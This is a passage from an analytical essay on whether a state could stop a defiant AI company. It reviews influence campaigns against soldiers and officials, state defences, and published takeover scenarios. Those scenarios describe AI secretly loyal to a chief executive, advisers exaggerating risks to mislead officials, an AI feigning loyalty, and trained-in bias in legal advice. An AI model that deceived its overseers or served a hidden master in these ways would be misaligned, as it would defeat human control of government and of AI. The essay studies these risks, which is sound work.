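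Neither report says how many soldiers the team tried to influence, how many left or how long they stayed away. Bay and Biteniece withhold the exact methods and how well they worked for security reasons. The published account is consistent with a success rate of about 1 per cent, if the team approached all 150 soldiers and two left, or 50 per cent, if it approached ten and five left.

It is also unclear why the soldiers left. The team ran four accounts in the names of real members of the armed forces, and a soldier who gets a message from an apparent colleague or superior may think the plan has changed. That soldier has been deceived about the order and has not decided to disobey it. Leaving an exercise for an hour also carries little risk, since it might bring a reprimand, while a soldier who abandons a real operation could go to prison.

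Facebook suspended three of the four impersonating accounts within a day, and the armed forces reported several fake pages and circulated a warning about one, but the researchers kept influencing soldiers. The experiment shows that strangers with little money can get some soldiers to disobey in an exercise, but not how often they would succeed. The researchers did the work by hand, whereas an AI model could now hold many such conversations at once. That would make it cheaper to reach a whole battalion, though soldiers would also have more chances to notice.

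### Threats and offers to commanders

Before the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, the United States contacted senior Iraqi officials individually, including by phone, and asked them to turn against Saddam Hussein. It also used leaflets to tell ordinary soldiers to surrender or go home. *Iraqi leaders are sent private e-mails and phone messages* (Buncombe, 2003) reported the campaign about a month before the war.

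Very few Iraqi soldiers surrendered at first. On the eve of the invasion, 17 crossed into Kuwait, which the Los Angeles Times' *Military's 'Weapon of Mass Persuasion'* (2003) called "hardly a mass defection". One reason was fear of reprisals. Salon (2003) pointed out that a general who received an email from the US Department of Defense could expect to be executed, because the regime monitored electronic messages. The after-action report of the US Army's Third Infantry Division later admitted that planners had underestimated this fear.

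The calls seem to have slowed down officials whom they failed to persuade. According to Stephen Hosmer, who studied the war for the RAND Corporation, a research institute, the callers spoke such fluent Arabic that many officials thought Saddam's own security services were testing their loyalty. These officials refused to cooperate, but they also used their telephones less or stopped using them, which made it harder for them to communicate in the days before the war. Press reports of secret contacts with Iraqi officers made senior leaders trust each other even less.

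Once the fighting began, huge numbers of Iraqi soldiers abandoned their weapons and went home, as the leaflets had asked. But Hosmer (2007), in *Why Was the Iraqi Resistance to the Coalition Invasion So Weak?*, lists five main causes of the collapse, including poor morale and the coalition's superior weapons, and the messages are not among them. The interviews with Iraqi officers suggest that the leaflets worked mostly by showing what American aircraft could do. One division commander said the leaflets fell so accurately that his soldiers felt they were in "a sniper's sight".

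American reviewers disagreed about the campaign. FAS's *Information Operations in Iraq* describes an army monograph that found such operations badly executed, while Psywarrior's *Operation Iraqi Freedom* cites a review that credited the broadcasts and leaflets with "considerable success" in causing inaction. The messages were delivered during the bombing, so it is hard to see how either review could have separated their effects.

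On 13 June 2025, the day Israel began bombing Iran, Persian speakers working for its security services telephoned senior Iranian officials to threaten them directly. *Israeli warning call to top Iranian general* (Strobel, Mekhennet and Torbati) describes a recording in which the caller gives a general 12 hours to escape with his wife and child and to make a video renouncing the regime. One person familiar with the operation estimated that Israel had contacted more than 20 people in positions of power.

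Nobody has confirmed that the general made the video, and he was apparently still in Iran about a week later. Western security officials saw no sign of defections among senior officers. An Israeli official claimed that the more serious candidates were refusing to replace the commanders Israel had killed. That would be a success for the campaign, since an official who declines a post hinders the state without betraying it, but the claim comes from Israel, which made the calls.

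When the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, the calls resumed on a larger scale. JNS's *Mossad is calling senior Iranian commanders and pressuring them to stand aside* reports hundreds of them. Ynet's *'Stand with your people or die'*, citing The Wall Street Journal, quotes a police commander who told his caller "I am not your enemy" and asked for help. He may have meant it, but the caller had just threatened to kill him, and most people would say something similar under that threat.

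Israel also sent soldiers a public message, hacking a popular prayer app to urge them to defect, an Israeli official told NPR (*Old-school tricks and AI tech are weapons in the Iran war*, 2026). The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik writes that the app had 37 million installations and that the messages arrived over half an hour, beginning with "Help has arrived!" and then promising amnesty. Coordination theory suggests that a public message like this was more likely than the private calls to start a wave of defections.

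No such wave followed. Two weeks into the war, Israeli officials privately told American diplomats that the regime was "not cracking", according to The Washington Post's *Israel urges Iranians to revolt but privately assesses they'll be 'slaughtered'* (2026). The Washington Institute's *For Iranians to Rise Up, a Clear Path for Regime Defectors* counts five high-level defections in the whole crisis, two of them before the war. Four of the defectors were diplomats and the fifth was an interior ministry official, so none was a military commander. Some soldiers left their posts, but late pay, neglect by commanders and worry about their families may explain that just as well as any message does.

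The Washington Institute blames the poor results partly on the offer. Donald Trump promised immunity to soldiers who laid down their arms, but nobody explained how to accept it or where a defector could safely go. An AI company could make a better offer to an American official, such as a well-paid job after a discreet delay, and the official would not have to flee the country. But bribing an official is a serious crime, and an American official could safely report such an offer, whereas Iraqi generals could not admit that they had received an email.

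The Iraqi officials' distrust of their telephones is the result most likely to carry over to a conflict with an AI company. If a newspaper reported that the company had approached several unnamed generals, the president might start to doubt all of them and check every instruction twice, which would gain the company time even if every general had refused.

### Propaganda made with AI

On 23 June 2025, Israel bombed Evin Prison in Tehran, where Iran holds many political prisoners. During the strikes, an account on X posted a video of an explosion at the prison gate. Several international news outlets republished it before BBC Persian identified it as fake. In *We Say You Want a Revolution*, Fittarelli, Deibert and colleagues (2025), who work with the Canadian research group Citizen Lab, traced the video to a network of more than 50 fake accounts that they call PRISONBREAK. They concluded that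 an Israeli agency or its contractor most likely ran the network. An Israeli official denied this to NPR.

The video was AI-generated, and it appeared so early that its makers probably knew about the strikes in advance. Within about 20 minutes of the last bomb, the accounts were urging people in Tehran to go to the prison and free the inmates. One of these posts got 46,000 views and more than 3,500 likes, while the rest got almost no response. As far as Fittarelli and colleagues could tell, no crowd came. The network may have paid for some of its audience, so the view counts may overstate its reach.

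PRISONBREAK targeted the Iranian public, but some of its material would also have suited soldiers. One post showed a fake BBC Persian headline about high-ranking officials fleeing the country. A police officer who believed it would have had less reason to fire on protesters for a government they thought was about to fall. As in the threshold example, the headline could have lowered the officer's estimate of how many others would keep obeying. There is no evidence that any officer stood aside because of it.

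The campaigns that OpenAI exposed in October 2026 relied less on AI-made material than one might expect. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations* describes a Russian and an Iranian operation that had used ChatGPT. The Russians ran a sham research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. Its local staff did genuine research and apparently did not know who employed them (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The operators used ChatGPT to fake leaked documents and write updates for their bosses, according to Huo (2026) in *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*.

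The Iranian operation invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026). It also posted AI-written comments on social media, which seem to have attracted little attention. Some of the Russian claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. In August, OpenAI had described another elaborate Russian campaign that reached relatively small audiences.

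These operations worked hard to borrow credibility from journalists and researchers, presumably because the audience didn't trust the governments running them. An AI company would have less need to do this, because it could openly hire a respected former general or a constitutional lawyer to argue that an order was illegal. Officials would probably take that person more seriously than fifty anonymous accounts.

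OpenAI could expose both operations because they used its product. That safeguard would be missing if the company running the campaign also owned the model. Independent researchers found PRISONBREAK by noticing that its accounts posted the same material at the same hours, but this took them months, and a standoff over a data centre might last only two weeks.

### Impersonating a leader

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion, a fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, telling his soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers put it on the website of a Ukrainian television channel and ran the same message in the channel's news ticker. The fake was poor, and the head looked too large for the body. The Ukrainian government had warned two weeks earlier that such a video might appear, and Zelensky quickly posted a genuine video dismissing it. No Ukrainian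 unit is known to have surrendered because of the fake.

In November 2023, fake videos of Ukraine's top general, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, called on soldiers to turn against Zelensky. According to Singh's theory of coups, a general is the right person to make such a call. Relations between the two men really were strained. Again, no unit is known to have responded. Both fakes were public, so the person being impersonated could answer in front of the same audience.

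An influence campaign can also imitate an official in private messages. In June 2025, someone used AI to copy the voice and writing style of the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio. The impostor contacted at least three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress through the messaging app Signal. American officials said the attempts had failed and were not very sophisticated. Even this small number of attempts led the State Department to warn its embassies.

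Criminals have had more success with impersonation. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's finance chief and several colleagues, all of whom were fakes. The employee made 15 transfers totaling about $25 million, and found out only after checking with head office. This is better evidence that impersonation can make a careful person act than the political cases are, because the employee did something costly and unusual on a false superior's instructions.

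A fake order to wait would seem less suspicious than the fake instruction that led an Arup employee to send $25 million. But that case is known because the fraud worked, and nobody counts the attempts that failed. A commander moving troops would be in regular contact with headquarters and would expect to hear about a halt from more than one person, so the deception would probably last only until the next routine call.

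### Telling troops openly that they may refuse

On 18 November 2025, six Democratic members of Congress, all of whom had served in the armed forces or the intelligence services, released a video telling soldiers and intelligence officers that they could and must refuse illegal orders. This is a correct statement of American military law. The members did not say which orders they had in mind.

Trump called the video seditious behaviour "punishable by death". The Pentagon opened an investigation into one of the six lawmakers, Senator Mark Kelly, who is still subject to military law as a retired Navy captain. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth censured him and began proceedings to reduce his retired rank and pension. The following month a grand jury declined to indict the lawmakers, and a federal judge blocked Kelly's punishment.

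No soldier is publicly known to have refused an order because of the lawmakers' video. Legal advice lines for troops received more calls that autumn, but callers were already worried about domestic deployments and American strikes on suspected drug boats. The video could also have had an effect that the public wouldn't see, such as a few staff officers asking a lawyer for a second opinion. The reminder that made troops more willing to disobey in the Human Security Lab's poll named a specific act, whereas soldiers who watched the video still had to work out whether a particular order was illegal.

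A company could be more precise than the lawmakers by publishing a judge's injunction and telling soldiers which actions it prohibits. However, it would lack the lawmakers' standing because it would be asking soldiers to protect its own property. The government's response to Kelly might also make retired officers reluctant to speak for the company. Even though the courts protected him, they may not want to spend their retirement in litigation.

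### Asking an AI whether an order is lawful

Soldiers and officials can now ask a chatbot whether an order is lawful and get an answer in seconds. The best-known example dates from December 2025, when the Pentagon gave its staff a version of Google's Gemini. Within days, a user described a scenario, closely resembling a recent American operation, in which a commander orders a second missile strike to kill the survivors of a destroyed boat. According to the news site Straight Arrow News, the assistant answered that the order was unambiguously illegal and that a service member would have to disobey it.

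The user was testing the assistant with a hypothetical case, and it was about the easiest possible, because the Pentagon's own law of war manual gives firing on shipwrecked people as an example of a clearly illegal order. The exchange shows that an official tool can advise soldiers to disobey, but not that anybody has done so on its advice. There seem to be no published figures on how often soldiers ask it such questions.

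An order to occupy a data centre would be a much harder case. An honest AI assistant would probably explain that the law is disputed and suggest asking a military lawyer. That advice would be sensible, but following it would take time. If the lawyers consulted the same assistant, they might all raise the same objection, so replacing one lawyer with another would do little to help the government.

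The targeted company might also have made the assistant that soldiers and officials use, and even a slight tendency to stress the legal risks could help the company. The government could switch to a competitor's model. If the assistant ran on the government's own systems, the company would have had to train the bias in beforehand, and testers might find it, particularly if they compared the model's answers about its maker with its answers about other companies.

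### What states do in reply

States have several defences against such campaigns, and most of them cost time or trust.

| Defence | Example | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticating orders | Codes, signed messages and calls back on a secure line | Each check delays a genuine order |
| Restricting phones | Russia banned soldiers from carrying connected devices | Civilian officials need theirs |
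| Warning people in advance | Ukraine predicted the fake surrender video | Makes people doubt genuine messages too |
| Answering in public | Zelensky's own video | Does not reach the target of a private call |
| Cutting communications | Iran shut down the internet during the 2026 war | Disrupts the whole country |
| Replacing commanders | Iran prepared four layers of senior officers | Needs loyal and competent substitutes |

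Authenticating orders is the most direct defense against impersonation. If an order passes through five people and each spends 20 minutes confirming it with the person above, the checks delay it by 100 minutes. That would have been far too long for Yoon's troops in Seoul, who were racing to stop a vote, but it would hardly matter to a government that planned to occupy a building for months. The delay would matter most if the company could copy its model weights elsewhere in an hour or two.

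Phone restrictions are hard to enforce even on soldiers. Estonian officers once made their troops jump into a lake to make sure nobody was carrying a smartphone. Bay and colleagues therefore emphasize education, clear rules and exercises in which a friendly team plays the manipulator. They also expect senior officers, decision-makers and their families to face highly personalised campaigns. A government can take an officer's phone for an afternoon, but it can't easily take phones from the officer's family or from civilian officials working from home.

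Iran has several acceptable commanders ready for each post, so it loses little when one of them hesitates. That is probably part of why threats to individual officers achieved so little there. The United States also has many generals who could replace one another, but it has fewer substitutes for the lawyers and cabinet members who must approve an order.

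## Scenarios and forecasts of an AI company defying a state

The threats to Iranian officers and the fake videos of Zelensky had little visible effect, but people who worry about AI companies expect those companies to have much better tools. Some have written scenarios in which a company's chief executive ends up stronger than the government. To prevent this, a country's leaders would have to see the danger, decide to act and get enforcers to carry out the order in time. Most writers focus on one of these steps and make assumptions about the others.

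In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* (October 2025), the state never confronts the company, because officials trust the AI that advises them. Other writers expect the state to fail at a different step, or not to fail.

| Work | Do leaders see the danger? | Do they give the order? | Do enforcers carry it out in time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, drone scenario | Yes, but as a monopoly problem | Yes, they try to break the company up | No, the company's drones act first |
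| AI Futures Project | No | No | The question never arises |
| Planned Obsolescence | Left open | Left open | Perhaps not, if they depend on the company's AI |
| Noahpinion | Yes, once AI looks likely to become a weapon of mass destruction | Yes | Taken for granted |

### Replacing soldiers with machines

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in their Forethought report that mature democracies rarely have military coups because soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. The coup statistics fit this, but such loyalty mainly gives soldiers a reason not to join a coup. A soldier loyal to the Constitution would refuse to fight for a company, but might also hesitate to move against it if a judge had forbidden the operation.

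In an August 2025 interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP, Davidson said that arms manufacturers do not use their weapons to seize power because they would need soldiers to operate them, whom the armed forces train to respect the law, and because several manufacturers would have to conspire. He thinks AI could remove both obstacles, since autonomous weapons need no soldiers and one to three companies might own all the most powerful AI.

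Machines have no pensions, relatives or fear of prison, so replacing soldiers with them would remove most of the known causes of hesitation. This would help the state at first, because robots that obeyed only the president would occupy a data centre without asking for a written order. Davidson is not confident that American law forbids such robots, since the Constitution's drafters did not anticipate them. But a president who no longer needed soldiers' consent could also use the robots against Congress or the courts, which is one of the report's main concerns.

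To reduce that risk, Forethought wants military AI to follow the law and sometimes to refuse orders that a leader insists are legal. In a dispute with an AI company, this could make hesitation a bigger problem than it is with human soldiers. Many orders against a company would be legally doubtful, and thousands of copies of one model would probably all hesitate over the same ones, so sending a different unit would not help. Davidson and his co-authors acknowledge that it is unclear what a machine should do when authorities disagree about what is legal.

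Military AI might also be easier to persuade than soldiers. The report suggests that someone with enough computing power could search for arguments that the AI would accept, including legal loopholes that human soldiers would not take seriously. The report discusses a president or a general doing this, but a company that had trained the model could test its arguments on an identical copy as many times as it liked, which is impossible with a human officer.

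*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) explains why a state might give up human enforcers without anyone planning a coup. It argues that institutions have served people's interests largely because they needed people to run them. Once machines do the work better, competition pushes leaders to use machines, and leaders who resist lose their positions to those who don't.

A company would still find it hard to gain secret control of an automated army. Davidson told AXRP that such an army would consist of hundreds of different AI systems running different equipment. The company's AI would have to design them all to ultimately obey the company's leader, while contractors reviewed the designs and the military looked for foreign sabotage. The company might not know in advance whether this would work. A president, as commander-in-chief, could openly demand loyal machines.

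A company could also build its own weapons. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company automates its whole workforce and builds a huge network of factories. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders the robots to build tiny drones that "neutralise" key military and government officials. Forethought considers it riskier and less plausible for a company to build up a military in secret from the start than to turn its existing industry to military use.

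This scenario depends on the government acting slowly. Davidson and his co-authors note that antitrust cases can take years and that American law allows monopolies that do not behave anti-competitively. However, a president who is angry with a company can act without first bringing an antitrust case. In the 2026 dispute with Anthropic, civilian agencies began cutting off Claude within hours of Donald Trump's post. A government that had noticed unexplained weapons production would have even more reason to hurry.

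### When most of the army stands aside

According to Forethought, even a partly automated army could be dangerous, because past coups have needed very few people. About 150 soldiers overthrew the president of Gabon in the 1960s, and ten carried out a coup in Ghana in 1981. Forethought adds that other units may fail to intervene out of inertia or fear of bloodshed, or because their commanders have been intimidated, the coup seems popular, or nobody understands what is happening until it is too late.

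In the AXRP interview, Davidson applied Singh's theory of coups to military AI. He said that if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent did nothing in a constitutional crisis, the 10 per cent would be enough. But he added that a third of an army cannot defeat the other two thirds if those soldiers know that they are all on the same side.

The Wagner mutiny supports the claim that many enforcers will stand aside, at least for a day. But Wagner had tanks, and inaction by most soldiers would help an AI company much less unless it had armed machines. The loyalty of 10 per cent of soldiers would be enough for the president to move against a company with no force of its own.

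The report also describes a scenario in which nearly all officers use the same AI adviser. A group of senior officers hacks it to tell everyone at once that a coup has broad military support and has already succeeded. A company that had built the adviser might not need to hack it. Each officer would get the message privately but could guess that the others had received it too, so it might work more like a radio broadcast. Officers could still telephone each other, and a few calls between commanders who had not agreed to support the coup would expose the lie.

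Davidson and his co-authors leave "powerful super-persuasion" out of their main analysis and don't say how plausible they find it. The term refers to AI so persuasive that its owner could talk people into handing over the government. The omission seems reasonable, because the effects measured in persuasion trials are far smaller and the report's main scenarios don't depend on it.

### The order that never comes

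In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the head of a fictional American company, OpenBrain, secretly makes its AI loyal to him in 2027. The president then sets up an oversight committee of officials and company representatives, and the executive appears to lose much of his power. Some members consider taking more control for themselves, but the AI talks them out of it by exaggerating the risks.

The committee and the AI then persuade the government to merge all American AI development into one project, supposedly to stay ahead of China. The president uses the Defense Production Act to transfer rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain. The rivals' chief executives suspect a plot, but officials dismiss this as envy. The military, after some reluctance, adopts weapons that the AI has helped to design. A politician close to the executive wins the 2028 election and makes him a special adviser,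 and he gradually replaces the other advisers with his own people. He could probably use the weapons to stage a coup, but he doesn't need to.

In this scenario, officials apply the Defense Production Act and soldiers stay loyal to an elected president, as the sceptic expects. Their obedience helps the executive because the government's orders now serve his interests. Evidence about soldiers who hesitate has almost no bearing on a scenario like this, because the outcome depends on what leaders believe.

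Nobody has tested whether an AI could influence leaders as thoroughly as it does in the scenario. The officials in the scenario rely on the same adviser for more than a year and have little to compare it with, since OpenBrain is three to six months ahead of its competitors and then absorbs them. The real government had more choice in 2026, because the Pentagon could replace Claude with other companies' models.

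The scenario acknowledges a weakness in its own assumptions. It assumes that the executive can give an AI the goals he wants, while no one else can find out what those goals are. But if outsiders can't check whom the AI serves, he may not be able to either. An AI that was only pretending to be loyal to him would look the same from outside as a loyal one. The scenario expresses the hope that this might deter a real executive.

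Daniel Filan raised a similar objection when he interviewed Davidson for AXRP, two months before the scenario appeared. He argued that someone with a comfortable life would be foolish to accept even a one-in-20 chance of handing the world to a hostile AI. Davidson replied that the company might have private tests that its AI had not learned to pass. He also expected companies to spread their AI widely whether or not they were plotting anything, so the plot might add little risk. But he agreed that executives who took the danger seriously would be more hesitant to put their AI into the military.

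Members of the AI Futures Project guess that, if AI itself does not take over, there is a 2 to 20 per cent chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator. If the chance of an AI takeover were 30 per cent, the overall chance of a dictator would be between 1.4 and 14 per cent. The same members think an "appropriately concerned" government should be able to prevent this outcome, for example by monitoring everyone at the company, including its head. They consider this considerably easier than ensuring that AI has no harmful goals of its own.

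### Relying on one company for protection

In a June 2026 essay in Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra describes how enforcers could become powerless even if they stay loyal. She compares AI to cars, which the police need to catch criminals who have cars. If only AI can stop AI-run hacking, fraud or drone attacks, the police and the army will need it too. The leading companies were only a few months apart when she wrote. But if AI speeds up AI research enormously, a lead of a few months could mean a huge difference in ability, and a government might have to rely on the leading company's AI for protection from that same AI.

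Cotra sees two ways for the company to use this position. It could sell the government an AI that is actually loyal to the company, which she compares to having foreign double agents run the state. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and quickly develop weapons that threaten the army.

The Pentagon's slow removal of Claude is only a mild test of her argument, because other companies had models that could take over the work. Without an adequate substitute, the government might have to choose between leaving the company alone and disarming itself. But Anthropic could not control the models already on the Pentagon's systems, so Cotra's first danger seems to require a hidden loyalty in the model.

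She proposes requiring companies to sell any model they use internally, and to train their models to obey the law rather than the company. Outside inspectors would have to check both. Selling every model would help the state only if it bought and learned to use them quickly.

One reader, Linch, commented that governments were much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or fully. In Rose Hadshar's scenario in 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, the US government also steps in and consolidates all American AI development in 2029. It does so because it is alarmed by China's progress, rather than by the American company's power. A government could therefore take control of a company for reasons unrelated to defiance, and could give the company's leaders a bigger role in doing so.

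### Why the state might still win

Ben Thompson, quoted by the technology writer Gruber (2026), compares powerful AI to nuclear weapons. He argues that if a private company had developed nuclear weapons and tried to dictate terms to the US military, the government would have a strong incentive to destroy the company. He thinks that unless Anthropic accepts a subordinate position, the government will destroy it or remove Dario Amodei.

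Readers disagreed about whether this would be right. Gruber took it as an argument against rule by corporations, while the journalist Nilay Patel called it "a full-throated case for fascism". Officers and government lawyers might be just as divided over an order to remove a chief executive, although commentators' disagreement is a poor guide to what people do under orders.

Thompson shows that a government would want to act, but one of his examples suggests that it might act too late. He notes that the United States can bomb Iran but not North Korea, because North Korea already has nuclear weapons. American leaders saw the danger for years and had strong reasons to stop North Korea from getting those weapons, but failed to do so.

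In a Noahpinion essay, Noah Smith says he thinks it unreasonable to expect any state to let a company control a godlike AI. He predicts that governments will try to seize such technology as soon as it seems likely to become a weapon of mass destruction. Yet he also complains that governments already let the public use AI agents that could become such weapons, with almost no oversight, and he suspects that this will continue until somebody uses one in a catastrophic attack. If so, leaders might not recognise the danger from a company until it had already used its power.

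Smith mentions that AI agents could send military units fake messages saying they are under attack. A company could use this technique to keep soldiers busy elsewhere without persuading any of them to disobey. Smith does not discuss whether enforcers would obey.

Steckler (2026), in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, argues that seizing power by military force is much harder than many people in AI safety suggest. He is writing about AI acting on its own, so only part of his argument applies to a chief executive, who has a legal identity, money and political friends. Steckler also expects policymakers and national security professionals to dismiss dramatic takeover scenarios. If he is right, that is another reason to doubt they would recognise a real attempt early.

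The US government's behaviour in 2026 suggests that it reacts more strongly to defiance than to danger. It tried to cut Anthropic off within days of a disagreement over contract terms. In September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had got into the websites of two federal agencies. That same month, according to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" pledge at the White House, as did Trump. The pledge left audits to the companies' own boards and gave no public authority the power to punish anyone. A chief executive who wanted to avoid an order might decide that it is best to stay friendly with the president, as the head of OpenBrain does.

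### Where the state is most likely to fail

A more recent forecast also treats an AI company's alliance with the government as a greater danger than its defiance. *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, a pseudonym, November 2026) puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future at about 23 per cent, assuming that superintelligence arrives this century and reliably does what its controllers want. Most of the risk involves a head of government, and one of the two largest routes is an alliance between a democratic leader and a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent.

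The main reason nonplus gives for the lower figure is that, as the sceptic argues, a government can see a company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it. The figure would be too low if officials relied on the company's AI to measure the company's power, or if the people who had to stop the company hesitated too long.

Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that leaders see the danger in time, a 70 per cent chance that they then order action against the company, and a 90 per cent chance that enforcers carry out the order in time. The state would have a 38 per cent chance of stopping the company (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.9). Perfectly obedient enforcers would raise this only to 42 per cent, whereas leaders who always saw the danger in time would raise it to 63 per cent.

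The numbers are invented, and the order of importance would change if enforcers were the least reliable part of the chain. The steps also affect one another. If leaders notice the danger late, a two-day delay by enforcers could matter far more than it would have a month earlier.
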